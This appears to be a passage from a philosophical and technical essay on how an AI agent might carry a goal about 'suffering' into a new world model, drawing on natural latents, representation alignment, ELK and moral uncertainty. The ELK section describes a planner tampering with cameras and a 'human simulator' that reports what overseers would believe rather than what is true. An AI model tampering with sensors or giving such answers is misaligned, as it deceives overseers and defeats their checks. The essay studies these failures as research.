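If a number in Alice's program consistently rises when she holds strong cards, it is more plausibly an estimate of winning than of losing. To read it as an estimate of losing, we would have to suppose that she has the rules of poker backwards. We therefore need to assume that most of her beliefs about poker are true, but this is much easier to accept than an assumption about which of her feelings count. Reading the mechanism escapes the theorem in the sense that it can distinguish between explanations that behaviour cannot, while relying less on assumptions about what people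 want.

It may help less with the fish. Suppose the agent finds a pattern of brain activity that appears in one of its makers whenever she thinks about an animal suffering. The agent then describes to her a trout that has damage signalling but no distress state. If the pattern appears, her idea of suffering may cover that trout, or she may just have winced at the thought of a wound, as the diner did at the thought of larvae. The pattern might also appear at half its usual strength. The agent would then still have to decide whether the trout counted, even though it knew exactly what was going on in her head.

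## Whether the new world model contains a counterpart of the old concept

The agent's decision would be easier if its new model contained exactly one thing that matched the old idea of suffering. Some concepts do carry over this way. People measured the temperature of gases before they knew that gases consist of molecules, and temperature still has a place in the molecular model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when someone can be sure in advance that a concept will have a counterpart in a different model, including one that nobody has thought of yet.

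### What a concept needs in order to carry over

Suppose someone tosses a biased coin 2,000 times. Ann explains the results with a single number, the coin's bias, which is its chance of landing heads. The bias is a latent variable, something a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. Ben predicts the same tosses with a neural network containing thousands of numbers. His network also has latent variables, but they look nothing like Ann's.

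Call the first thousand tosses X₁ and the second thousand X₂, and write Λ for a latent variable. Λ satisfies mediation if the two halves are independent once we know it:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

The bias satisfies this condition. Someone who doesn't know the bias can learn a lot about the second half from the first, since 700 heads in the first half make about 700 likely in the second. Someone who knows that the bias is 0.7 learns nothing more about the second half from the first.

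Λ satisfies redundancy if either half is enough to reveal it, so that no uncertainty about Λ remains:

H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

The bias nearly satisfies this condition, because the proportion of heads in either half will usually be within about three percentage points of the bias. Many variables satisfy only one of the two conditions, but a natural latent is a latent variable that satisfies both, at least approximately.

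| Variable | Are the halves independent once we know it? | Does either half reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The full record of the first half | Yes | No, because the second half does not |
| Whether the coin favours heads or tails | No | Almost always |
| The coin's bias | Yes | Yes, to within a few percentage points |

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Ann and Ben give the same probability to every possible result, and that each has latent variables that satisfy mediation. They prove that Ann can then be certain that her latent variable is a function of Ben's, whatever his are, if and only if hers is a natural latent. In the coin example, anyone who knew the values of Ben's latent variables could in principle work out the bias.

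A natural latent is enough because each half of the tosses carries the information about the bias. Ben's latent variables account for everything the two halves have in common, so those variables must carry that information too.

Weaker conditions would not guarantee a counterpart. Suppose Ben's latent variable is a copy of the first half. It satisfies mediation trivially, because someone who knows the whole first half has nothing left to learn from it. For Ann's latent variable to be a function of Ben's, the first half alone must reveal it. Ben could also have copied the second half, so the second half alone must reveal it too, which is the redundancy condition. The conditions are the most general ones in the sense that, although another of Ann's concepts may have a counterpart in Ben's model, she can't count on it unless she knows more about his model.

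The theorem guarantees only that Ben's variables determine the bias. They may also contain much other information, so the bias may not determine them. If Ben also has a natural latent over the same two halves, then his and Ann's each determine the other, but Ann still has to find the translation. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* imagines a researcher who searches a network like Ben's and finds some internal activity that makes two batches of results independent. The researcher can conclude that this activity encodes the bias, but the theorem does not help the researcher find it.

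Few real concepts meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also work out what happens when there are small errors. One example is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first thousand tosses of a coin. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, someone who sees only the second thousand tosses has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer. Any latent variables that fully explain the tosses therefore leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about it.

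The coin's exact bias is only a noisy natural latent, because a thousand tosses can't reveal its tenth decimal place. Lorell (2026), in *Redux: (∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, gave a computer-checked proof that whenever a noisy natural latent exists, the observations also determine a variable that nearly satisfies the strict conditions. This variable's total error is at most 1,771 times that of the noisy latent, and later work has cut the factor to 96. That is still too large to be reassuring, because a noisy latent with a total error of 0.01 bits might correspond to a strict one with an error of 0.96 bits, which is close to complete ignorance about a yes-or-no question. Lorell expects the true factor to be about 2.

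The theorem applies only once Ann and Ben agree on every prediction about the coin. More tosses can't then favour one model over the other, because both models give each result the same probability. Ann finds out that her concept has a counterpart by reasoning about probabilities she already has.

She and Ben need to agree only about the two halves. But small differences between their predictions can do more damage than small errors in mediation or redundancy, and the theorem does not cover them in general. This limitation matters for an agent that changes its world model, because it usually does so when the new model predicts better. The agent can most safely rely on the theorem in the parts of the world that its old model already predicted well.

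### When one concept becomes two

For the fish agent, those parts were the mammals. Let X₁ be a recording from the nerves around an injury and X₂ a recording from the animal's brain a minute later. Suppose the nerve recording shows only whether there is damage signalling, the brain recording shows only whether there is a distress state, and any other variation in them is independent noise. In mammals, damage signalling and distress always occurred together. Suffering was therefore a natural latent, because the agent could tell from either recording whether the animal was suffering, and the recordings were independent once it knew that.

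The example now includes trout that have damage signalling but no distress state. Half of all the animals are uninjured, a quarter are injured mammals and a quarter are injured trout. The table shows, in bits, how far each candidate falls short of the conditions. A natural latent would have a zero in every column.

| Candidate | Dependence between recordings it leaves unexplained | Uncertainty about it after the nerve recording | Uncertainty about it after the brain recording |
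|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering, in mammals only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Damage signalling, with trout | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Distress state, with trout | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both properties as a pair, with trout | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| No latent variable at all, with trout | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |

Once the trout are included, nothing satisfies both conditions exactly. The agent can no longer tell from the nerve recording whether there is distress, or infer from a brain without distress that the nerves are quiet. The theorem still holds, but the agent has no natural latent over these two recordings for it to apply to.

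The agent could look for natural latents in other observations. Two nerves from the same wound might each reveal whether there is damage signalling, and two regions of the brain might each reveal whether there is distress. Each property would then be a natural latent over its own pair of recordings, and the agent would have two counterparts of the old concept instead of one. The rule that two natural latents determine each other would not link them, because it applies only to latents that are natural over the same observations. In mammals the two properties determined each other anyway, much as rest mass and relativistic mass did at the speeds Newtonians could measure.

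So a concept is natural only relative to a set of observations. *A visual guide to natural latents* illustrates this with a field of tall yellow sunflowers and short red tulips, where a plant's species is a natural latent between its height and colour. If somebody painted every tulip blue, anyone who defined tulips as red flowers would need a new model. The fish agent is worse off than that person, because the paint creates no doubt about which plants are tulips.

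Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation describes such splits in more detail. In it, a model can have many latent variables, each of which affects a different group of observations. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* shows that Wentworth and Lorell's result about two natural latents is a special case of one of Eisenstat's theorems. If two agents' models both meet his conditions perfectly, the agents will also agree about the separate latent variables. Two such agents could agree that nerves have one latent variable and brains have another, and still not know which one a goal about suffering refers to.

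### Do separate systems form the same concepts?

Computer scientists have also tested experimentally whether two artificial systems have matching concepts. Many programs represent a text as an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Different programs produce lists that look unrelated, even for the same text. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a translator between pairs of these programs. For each pair, it learned from a million passages embedded by one program and a million different passages embedded by the other, so it was never given the same text in both forms.

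The researchers trained the translator to meet several requirements. An embedding translated into the other form and back had to return close to where it started, as in de Blanc's method for matching world models. Embeddings that were similar before translation had to remain similar afterwards. The researchers also trained a second network to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, and the translator learned to produce embeddings that this network misclassified as genuine. When the researchers removed any one of the main components, the translator stopped working.

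To test it, they translated an embedding and checked whether the nearest genuine embedding belonged to the same text. Three of the five main text programs share an underlying architecture, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation. Pairs with different architectures are more informative, because their embeddings matched no better than chance without translation.

| Material, for programs with different architectures | Texts to choose from | How often the right text came first |
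|---|---|---|
| Passages like those used in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Passages translated to or from CLIP, a program that learned partly from images | 8,192 | 0–72% |

The result in the top row is remarkable because a random guess would be right about once in 8,000 tries. It shows that these programs arrange ordinary English passages in much the same way. The lower rows show that this similarity can break down quickly on unfamiliar material. Training was also unstable, and the researchers kept the best of several attempts.

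Jha and colleagues did not ask whether the translation they found was the only one that fitted. In *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) prove when only one translation fits. If the data are spread evenly over a sphere, every rotation leaves the distances between points and the overall pattern unchanged, so a translator trained only on distances and patterns could end up with any of these rotations. The right translation is unique exactly when the data have no such symmetry. Nearly all data, in a precise sense, lack such symmetry, because an arbitrarily small change is enough to break it.

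Near-symmetries can still lead to a wrong translation. When Syrota and colleagues matched two systems that had learned to represent photographs of faces, 28 of their 35 attempts succeeded. In the other seven, the translator paired most faces with their mirror images. Flipping a set of photographs from left to right hardly changes its overall pattern, so the wrong translation fitted almost as well as the right one. De Blanc's method had the same problem with two identical rooms, except that there the competing translations fitted equally well.

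The proof assumes that each system represents different things differently, so neither can merge things that the other distinguishes. This assumption fails when an agent has just discovered a new distinction. The fish agent's old model used the same value for an animal with damage signalling and an animal in distress, and a one-to-one translation cannot map that value to two different ones.

A system can also recover all the right information but mix the concepts together. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) studied a method that learns to represent the world from unlabelled data. They prove that, in worlds whose hidden variables are independent of one another and change with random noise, the method is certain to recover those variables, up to a rotation, only if each has a bell-shaped distribution. Suppose damage signalling and distress were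 two such variables, measured by degree. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the system's two variables would be proportional to their sum and their difference. Together these would contain all the information about damage signalling and distress, but neither would represent just one of them.

Critics have a simpler explanation for the agreement between systems. All of these systems have similar designs and learned from text, photographs and measurements that people made at a human scale and for human purposes. They may therefore have converged on patterns in human records rather than on divisions that any intelligent observer would find. The weak results for medical records and for CLIP fit this explanation, but they would also be expected if the translator needed more varied training.

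Syrota and colleagues answer part of the criticism. They matched pairs of systems trained on separate sets of lung cells. Their method found the correct counterpart for up to 38% of 10,000 new cells, compared with one in 10,000 by chance, and it found a cell of the right type about nine times in ten. Shared training examples can't explain these results, but a shared source of data still could, because all the cells came from the same tissue and research project, and the systems ran the same software.

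Even the best examples also depend on how an observer chooses to divide the system. Wentworth and Lorell give temperature as a natural latent over large, well-separated portions of a gas, since each portion reveals it. A single molecule does not reveal the temperature, so an observer who divided the gas into molecules would not find that latent. The theorem assumes that both agents accept the same division.

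This criticism matters most to someone who wants to know whether concepts are objective. The fish agent only needs the concept its makers had, and it learned about suffering from the same mammals they did. If agreement comes from shared experience, the agent and its makers probably agree about mammals. But neither formed the concept by studying fish, so their agreement about mammals does not settle what either should say about trout.

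### Two translators that agree on every case people can check

Even if a good translation exists, the agent may not be able to tell when it has found one. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, describes this problem. In its example, a system predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program chooses actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that the pictures looked good whatever was happening. To predict the pictures, the system may have to represent the tampering internally, and people would like to be able to ask it about that.

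Suppose the fish agent has a system that accurately predicts camera footage from a fish farm, and wants to use it to find out whether a particular trout has the distress state. The agent trains a translator to answer this from the system's internal activity, using cases that human experts labelled after watching the footage. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center's call for solutions, distinguishes two things the translator might become. One is a direct translator, which converts what the system represents about the trout into human terms. The other is a human simulator, which works out what a person would see and what they would conclude from it.

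| Trout | What the system represents | What experts conclude from footage | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injured, and has stopped feeding | Distress | Distress | Distress | Distress |
| Uninjured, and feeding normally | No distress | No distress | No distress | No distress |
| Injured, and paralysed by a drug that does not relieve distress | Distress | No distress | Distress | No distress |

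The two translators give the same answer whenever the experts are right, so even a million more cases like the first two rows would not change the odds between them. Similarly, the vet's records were not enough to separate what she wanted from how she chose. The third case would distinguish the translators, but adding it to the training data would make things worse, because the experts would label that trout "no distress" and training would penalise the direct translator for its correct answer.

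The theorem on natural latents doesn't help here. No one can infer the distress state from footage of the paralysed trout alone, so the state fails the theorem's redundancy condition for footage.

If the labels can't favour the direct translator, something else about the training has to. One proposal was to reward answers that are hard to predict or that change when the system's internal state changes, since a translator that only guesses from the footage might keep giving the same answer. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A translator could use the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick which of the situations consistent with the footage to report. Its answers would be hard to predict and would change with the internal state, but they would still be guesses from the footage.

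Later work has made the problem more precise but hasn't solved it. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use causal diagrams to define what it means for an AI system to honestly report its beliefs about things people can't observe. They find that a natural way for a system to generalize from its training is to give the answers people would judge to be true, whether or not it believes them.

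Other researchers try to find the answer using a probe, a small program that learns to recognise a pattern in a model's internal activity. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that, after limited training, probes for true statements work reasonably well on new kinds of question. It also reports that the main difficulty is finding patterns that stay reliable when people can't verify the answers.

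*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that such probes may detect how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. More encouragingly, another probe, built to recognise statements that people in a past era believed, responded to a pattern almost unrelated to the one for truth. The model seems to represent "true" and "people believed this" separately, which is the difference between the direct translator and the human simulator. However, the researchers could tell which pattern was which because they knew which old beliefs were false, and nobody has a list of the false beliefs that experts hold today.

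*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead proposes training a language model to answer for evaluators ranging from poor to good, then asking it to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. For the fish agent, the evaluators might be people with cameras, then people with cameras and heart monitors, then people who also have brain recordings. Their labels would move closer to the direct translator's answers at each step, which is better evidence than one fixed set of labels. But the model still has to extrapolate beyond the best evaluator it has seen. It might extrapolate to what is true or to what people would believe if their instruments were a little better, and the training cases would fit both.

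### Whether the goal follows the counterpart

Suppose the agent overcomes these difficulties and learns exactly what happens in an injured trout. Suppose it finds that it can tell from any region of the trout's brain whether the trout is in a distress state, but that the nerves around a wound fire so differently that it can't infer from any one of them what the others are doing. The distress state is then a natural latent in trout and damage signalling is not, so the new model has one clear counterpart for suffering.

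This favours reading 2 to some extent, because people tend to have words for things that are natural in this sense. But they also care about things that aren't. *A visual guide to natural latents* mentions what counted as polite in Victorian society, a category that depends almost entirely on social background. An agent with the goal of being polite to Victorians should still follow their etiquette, including which fork to use, and not switch to being kind just because kindness is easier to recognise across cultures.

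The agent therefore needs to estimate how probable it is that its goal follows the clean counterpart when there is only one. Suppose its estimate is 0.8 and, before studying the trout, it thinks the two properties are equally likely to be the clean one. Finding exactly one clean counterpart would then be a signal with q = 0.8, which is worth 2 in the choice between the three programmes. If the agent expects to find exactly one with probability c, and would otherwise learn nothing about the reading, the study is worth 2c. Waiting loses 1, so the agent should wait only if c is more than one half. If its estimate were 0.6 instead of 0.8, the study would be worth nothing as evidence about the reading, even if it were certain to find exactly one.

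The agent can study trout to learn whether the old concept has only one clean counterpart, but it can't determine this way whether the figure should be 0.8 or 0.6, because that depends on whether its goal was meant to follow the counterpart at all.

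## What thinking can settle when observation cannot

If the agent's makers never considered whether its goal should follow a clean counterpart in a new model, studying them won't help answer that question. The agent could still have a good reason to delay its permanent choice, because it could use the time to think about what it already knows.

### Probability for agents that have not finished thinking

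Standard probability theory gives this kind of delay no value. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why, using the example of the 87,653rd digit of pi, which we could calculate but haven't.

The rules of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then it could not have been anything else, so every statement implies that it is a 7, including 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that obeys the rule must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Such an agent already knows the result of every calculation, so by Good's formula it gains nothing from doing one. Garrabrant and colleagues trace this difficulty back to at least 1950, when Good discussed it.

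In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed relaxing the rule so that a person's probabilities have to be consistent with one another only across the possibilities the person has not yet ruled out, even if some of those contain a hidden contradiction. Before calculating the digit, we can give each of the ten candidates a probability of 0.1. When we finish, we rule out nine of them. Finishing a calculation then works like making an observation, and we can work out how valuable it is in the same way.

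The fish agent, for example, has an argument against reading 1. Its makers believed that patients under a general anaesthetic do not suffer, although their nerves go on signalling damage. The agent has not checked whether the argument holds up. It would fail if the makers only meant that patients don't remember the operation. Suppose the agent thinks there is a one-third chance that the argument holds, in which case reading 2 has probability 0.9. If the argument fails, reading 2 has probability 0.3. (These average out to the one half it started with.) After checking, the agent will choose programme B, worth 9, or programme A, worth 7:

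⅓ × 9 + ⅔ × 7 ≈ 7.7.

Programme C is worth 6 now, so checking the argument is worth about 1.7, which is more than the 1 lost by waiting. Checking it requires no new data.

Hacking's proposal doesn't include a method for arriving at the one-third. Garrabrant and colleagues offer a partial answer, which they call logical induction. They imagine a market with a share for every mathematical statement. A share pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so its price acts as a probability. An algorithm has to set sensible prices before proofs arrive. Roughly, this means that no trader with a quickly computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If the algorithm kept pricing "this digit of pi is a 7" at 50 cents for one distant digit after another, a trader could profit without limit by selling those shares, so the prices have to settle near 10 cents.

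Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such an algorithm exists. Its probabilities become consistent in the long run, and it learns to trust its later probabilities more than its current ones. An agent needs some trust of this kind to have any reason to stop and think, since thinking is pointless if the agent expects it to be misleading.

The algorithm is of limited practical use to the fish agent because it is very inefficient and its guarantees apply only eventually. It also doesn't choose what to think about, which the agent has to decide. And if a statement has neither a proof nor a refutation, the probability the algorithm assigns to it settles somewhere between 0 and 1. An agent that sees a probability hovering around 0.5 can't tell whether a proof will eventually be found.

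Even when a conjecture will eventually be proved, it is hard to predict when. Garrabrant and colleagues open their paper with the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers that Riemann put forward in 1859, as an example of a conjecture with plenty of evidence but no proof. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, released a proof on 20 November 2026. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct. Mathematicians took 167 years to find a proof, although they needed no new data to do so.

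Most of them, though, learned the answer by being told it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, points out that the checks establish the result without explaining it. Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. A mathematician who accepts the theorem because several independent checkers passed it has learned a mathematical truth by observing what computers did. The fish agent might likewise be able to use someone else's thinking.

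### What moral information is worth

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, extend the usual calculation to moral questions. They use "moral information" to mean anything that ought to change a person's confidence in a basic moral claim. It could be an argument, an experience or an intuition.

Their main example is a foundation with $10 million to give away. Its director can fund bed nets against malaria, which provide one extra year of healthy human life for every $100, or 100,000 years in total. Or she can fund campaigns for cage-free eggs, which would spare 3,800 hens a year in a cage for every $100, or 380 million hens in total. She is 99% sure that sparing a hen a year in a cage has no moral value, and she gives a 1% chance to the view that it is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. If that view is right, the egg campaigns are worth 3.8 million healthy human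 years. Given the 1% chance, their expected value is only 38,000 years, so she should buy the nets.

Suppose she could find out for certain whether the hens matter. She would almost certainly learn that they don't, and buy the nets as before. But there is a 1% chance she would switch and do extra good worth 3.7 million healthy years. The answer is therefore worth 37,000 healthy years to her, and she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million for it.

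Nobody can give her certainty, but she could read what philosophers have written about animals. How useful this is depends on how often she thinks the majority view among philosophers is right on such questions.

| How often philosophers are right | Chance that they favour the hens | Her probability that hens matter if they do | Value of finding out, in healthy years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 100% | 37,000 |
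| 90% | 10.8% | 8.3% | about 23,000 |
| 75% | 25.5% | 2.9% | about 3,000 |
| 70% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0 |

In the second row, a verdict in favour of the hens would probably be mistaken, since it raises her probability only to 8.3%. She should still switch to the egg campaigns, because 8.3% of 3.8 million is far more than 100,000. If the reliability were below about 73%, no verdict would change her decision, so the reading would be useless to her. The fish agent's signal stopped being useful for the same reason at 60%.

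MacAskill and colleagues made up the 1% and the hundredth, though they tried to choose opinions that a real foundation might hold. The result also depends on how she compares the two views. They assume that a year of human life is worth the same on both, so the second view makes hens more important without making people less important.

In another of their examples, the agent gives up time to learn the answer, which makes it closer to the fish agent's problem. Sophie can become a lawyer and support her relatives, or work for a charity and save a hundred lives abroad. She is 95% sure that helping her family matters a hundred times as much as helping strangers, and gives 5% to the view that both matter equally. On these numbers she should become a lawyer, but she should also be willing to spend just over 16 years of a 40-year career studying ethics if that would make her certain of the answer.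 MacAskill and colleagues don't recommend that she study for this long. It is the most she should be willing to give up, and she might learn most of what she needs in two or three years.

These calculations assume that the person will keep maximising expected value whatever she learns. That is reasonable if she is learning about hens, but the method fails if she is learning about how to make decisions.

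### Rita and the oracle

Russell shows this with a character called Rita. She has a sticker worth 32 to her, which she can keep or gamble on a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, she wins a coffee mug worth 96, and otherwise she gets nothing. Rita knows that one of two decision theories is correct and thinks each equally likely. One is expected utility theory, on which the gamble is worth 48, so she should take it.

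The other theory is risk-averse. To value a gamble, we start with its worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of getting at least that much. Rita's gamble is then worth 0 + (½)² × 96 = 24, so she should keep her sticker.

Before she chooses, Rita can ask an oracle which theory is correct, for free. If it is expected utility theory, she will gamble, and if it is the risk-averse theory, she will pass. Consulting the oracle therefore gives her a one-quarter chance of 96, a one-quarter chance of 0 and a one-half chance of 32. Its expected utility is 40. On the risk-averse theory it is worth

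(¾)² × 32 + (¼)² × 64 = 22.

| Option | Expected utility theory | Risk-averse theory | Average of the two | Average when we use each theory only where it is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 | 36 |
| Consult the oracle | 40 | 22 | 31 | 40 |
| Pass | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |

According to both theories, consulting the oracle is worse than gambling. So if either theory is the whole truth about how to decide, Rita should not ask which one is correct, even though asking is free. Averaging the two theories doesn't give her a reason to ask, since the average ranks consulting the oracle last. Neither does any other way of combining them that ranks one option above another whenever both theories do.

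Good's theorem does not apply to Rita, because she isn't certain that she will maximise expected utility after hearing the answer. But it still seems perverse to turn down free advice about how to choose well.

Russell's solution begins with why the oracle is worth only 40 under expected utility theory. Half the time, Rita will learn that the risk-averse theory is correct and keep a sticker worth 32 instead of taking a gamble worth 48. Under expected utility theory, this is a loss, but it happens only when expected utility theory is false. Russell asks why anyone should care how a theory rates an option in cases where the theory is false.

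So we can use each theory only for the cases where it is correct. If expected utility theory is correct, Rita will gamble after consulting the oracle, which is worth 48 on that theory. If the risk-averse theory is correct, she will pass, which is worth 32 on that theory. The average is 40, so Rita should consult the oracle. The other two options still score 36 and 32, because their outcomes don't depend on which theory is correct.

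This works in general. Russell proves that a rule for combining theories will always favour learning the correct one only if it combines them in roughly this way and every theory that might be correct has enough weight to break ties. Rita could not, for instance, just follow the theory she finds most probable.

### Why Rico should not look at the coin

The requirement to give every theory some weight creates a problem in Russell's second case. Rico is also unsure which of the two theories is correct. He can pass and get 23 for certain, or accept a gamble whose payoff depends on two coin tosses and on which theory is correct.

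| Which theory is correct | Gamble pays if both coins land heads | Gamble pays if only the first lands heads | Gamble pays if the first lands tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility theory | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Risk-averse theory | 96 | 0 | 32 |

If expected utility theory is correct, gambling and passing are equally good. If the risk-averse theory is correct, the gamble is worth 22 by the same sum as before, slightly less than 23, so Rico should pass.

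But suppose he can look at the first coin before he decides. Under the risk-averse theory, the gamble is then worth (½)² × 96 = 24 if the coin landed heads and 32 if it landed tails. Both are more than 23, and it is still a tie under expected utility theory, so Rico should gamble whatever he sees. He knows in advance that looking would lead him to accept the gamble, and he has already worked out that passing is better. He should therefore refuse to look, even though looking is free and how the coin landed is an ordinary fact about the world.

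The trouble arises because, under the risk-averse theory, each half of Rico's gamble is worth more than 23 on its own, but the whole is worth less than 23. This can't happen with expected utility, because the value of the whole is always the average of the values of its parts.

So if there is any chance that risk aversion is rational, an agent that always welcomes information about which decision theory is correct cannot also always welcome information about the world. Even if risk aversion is actually irrational and expected utility theory is correct, Rico should still look away from the coin because he isn't sure the theory is correct.

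At least one of the two principles has to be rejected. Russell finds the conflict puzzling and doesn't choose between them. Harris agrees that information about decision theory isn't always worth having, but for a simpler reason. Someone who learns that a pessimistic theory is correct may find that their options are worse than they thought, yet have no reason to choose differently.

### What this means for two readings of a goal

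The lesson from Rita also applies to the fish agent. Suppose an oracle could tell the agent which reading is correct, and the agent planned to adopt the matching programme. If we value this plan by reading 1 throughout, it is worth 10 when the oracle names reading 1 and 0 when it names reading 2, or 5 on average. It is also worth 5 by reading 2. Programme C is worth 6 on both readings, so an agent that valued the plan this way would choose C and turn down free and perfect information, although we calculated earlier that such information is worth 4. If we use each reading only where it is correct, the plan is worth 10, as it should be. An agent that instead uses one reading throughout has much the same fault as Armstrong's agent that preferred not to ask whether it should bake cakes or kill people.

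Rico's problem does not apply to the fish agent. The two interpretations of its values disagree about how bad certain outcomes are, but both allow it to average over risks in the ordinary way. Russell notes that the conflict need not arise for disagreements of this kind. An agent can consistently welcome both facts about trout and arguments about what suffering is.

The problem would return if one of the readings included an attitude to risk. When the makers asked the agent to reduce suffering, they might have wanted less suffering on average, or they might have wanted to be confident that nothing would go terribly wrong, even if that meant a worse average. An agent that is unsure which they wanted is in Rico's position, and it could do better by not running a free trial of its programmes.

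### Is there a line between facts and concepts?

All of this treats questions for observation and questions for thought as separate. W. V. Quine argued in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) that no sharp line divides them. On his view, we test our beliefs against the evidence as a group. We can keep any belief after a surprising experiment if we change enough of the others, but we might also someday have good reason to drop it. He included the laws of logic, and mentioned a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up the law of excluded middle, on which either a statement or its negation is true. If Quine is right, thinking cannot establish once and for all that suffering requires distress, because a strange enough discovery about brains could make it reasonable to think otherwise.

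Chalmers has replied to Quine in two steps. The first is that people can stop accepting a sentence without changing their minds about the world. Suppose someone was confident that damage signalling without distress, if biologists ever found it, would not be suffering. Biologists then find exactly that and nothing else relevant, but the person now calls it suffering. According to Chalmers, the person either made a mistake in reasoning, before or after the discovery, or now uses the word differently. Quine is right that we can give up any sentence, but sometimes that only shows that words can change their meaning.

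The second step is Chalmers's argument that an ideal reasoner with a complete description of the world could work out every other truth from it, without needing definitions. People do this on a small scale all the time. If you tell them about a man who looks at a stopped clock and happens to get the time right, most will judge that he didn't know what time it was, although there is no agreed definition of knowledge. If we can reach verdicts from descriptions in this way, then reasoning from a description is a separate task from filling it in.

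A follower of Quine can object that nobody knows what an ideal reasoner would conclude, and that calling the surprised person's earlier judgement a mistake assumes the distinction Chalmers is trying to draw. Neither side has an obvious way to win this argument.

The objection is stronger in practice. An ideal reasoner could think through every possible trout in advance, but real reasoners usually don't notice a question until they meet a case that raises it. Few people had reason to ask whether someone with a stopped heart might be alive until surgeons began restarting hearts. A trout study could help the fish agent notice a question in the same way, even if its results would be the same whichever reading was correct. Such results would not be evidence for either reading, but they could be a premise in an argument for one.

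Chalmers's complete description also includes what every creature experiences, because he doesn't think physics alone settles that. If the agent knew whether a trout feels anything when its nerves fire, it would have much more to reason from than if it had only a list of nerve signals. No scan shows this directly, so the agent could make every observation available to it and still lack a premise.

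### Other people's conclusions

Thinking takes time, and other people may have already done some of it. Podgorski, in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, argues that beliefs about morality and beliefs about plain facts bear on each other. He imagines a wise friend, Ulrikke, who spends her Saturdays volunteering for whichever cause she judges worthiest. If you became convinced that relieving poverty was the worthiest cause, you would expect to find her at the homeless shelter. Conversely, if you find her at the shelter, and she tends to be right about such things, you have some evidence that relieving poverty is the worthiest cause.

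The fish agent could look for people who have thought hard about whether damage signalling without distress is suffering. If one such person is right 70% of the time, their verdict is worth 1, which is exactly what the agent loses by waiting. If three of them reached their views independently, the majority will be right about 78% of the time, and their verdicts together are worth about 1.8. But if all three took their view from the same book, the second and third verdicts add nothing. So the agent should ask them how they reached their views as well as what those views are.

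This is different from surveying ten thousand people about how they use the word "suffering". Their first reactions are evidence about usage, whereas a considered verdict is evidence about where the arguments lead. (Some philosophers doubt that anyone should adopt a moral belief just because somebody else holds it.)

An expert's verdict can be useful even when it leaves the agent as unsure as before about which reading is correct. In another of Podgorski's cases, an angel that never lies and knows what is good leaves a box on Heloise's doorstep and tells her that something very good will happen if she opens it. The box contains a rare creature, either an azzip or a buzzip. On theory A, releasing an azzip is worth +1 and releasing a buzzip is worth −2. On theory B, these values are swapped. Heloise thinks the two theories are equally likely.

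Suppose she also thinks the two creatures are equally likely to be in the box, and treats this question as separate from which theory is correct. Opening the box is then worth −0.5 on average, so she should leave it shut. But she trusts the angel, so she knows that the box contains an azzip if theory A is correct and a buzzip if theory B is. Opening it is worth +1 either way, so she should open it, even though the angel has not told her which theory is correct or what is in the box.

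The fish agent might therefore do better to ask someone who understands both fish and suffering which programme to choose. That person may be able to answer, and the agent could reasonably take the advice without learning which reading the adviser had in mind.

### How long thinking takes

An agent that plans to wait for an argument needs some idea of how long good arguments take. The PhilPapers surveys, in which David Bourget and Chalmers asked professional philosophers for their views in 2009 and 2020, offer some evidence. In both years, about 59% accepted or leaned towards the view that free will is compatible with determinism. Support for moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, rose from about 56% to 62%. Support for physicalism about the mind fell by about five points, to 52%. Support for the distinction that Quine attacked, between truths of meaning and truths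 of fact, fell from about 65% to 62%.

Those are small changes for eleven years of work by a whole profession. If support for moral realism kept growing at the same rate, it would take about another sixty years to reach 95%. The fish agent might therefore conclude that it shouldn't wait.

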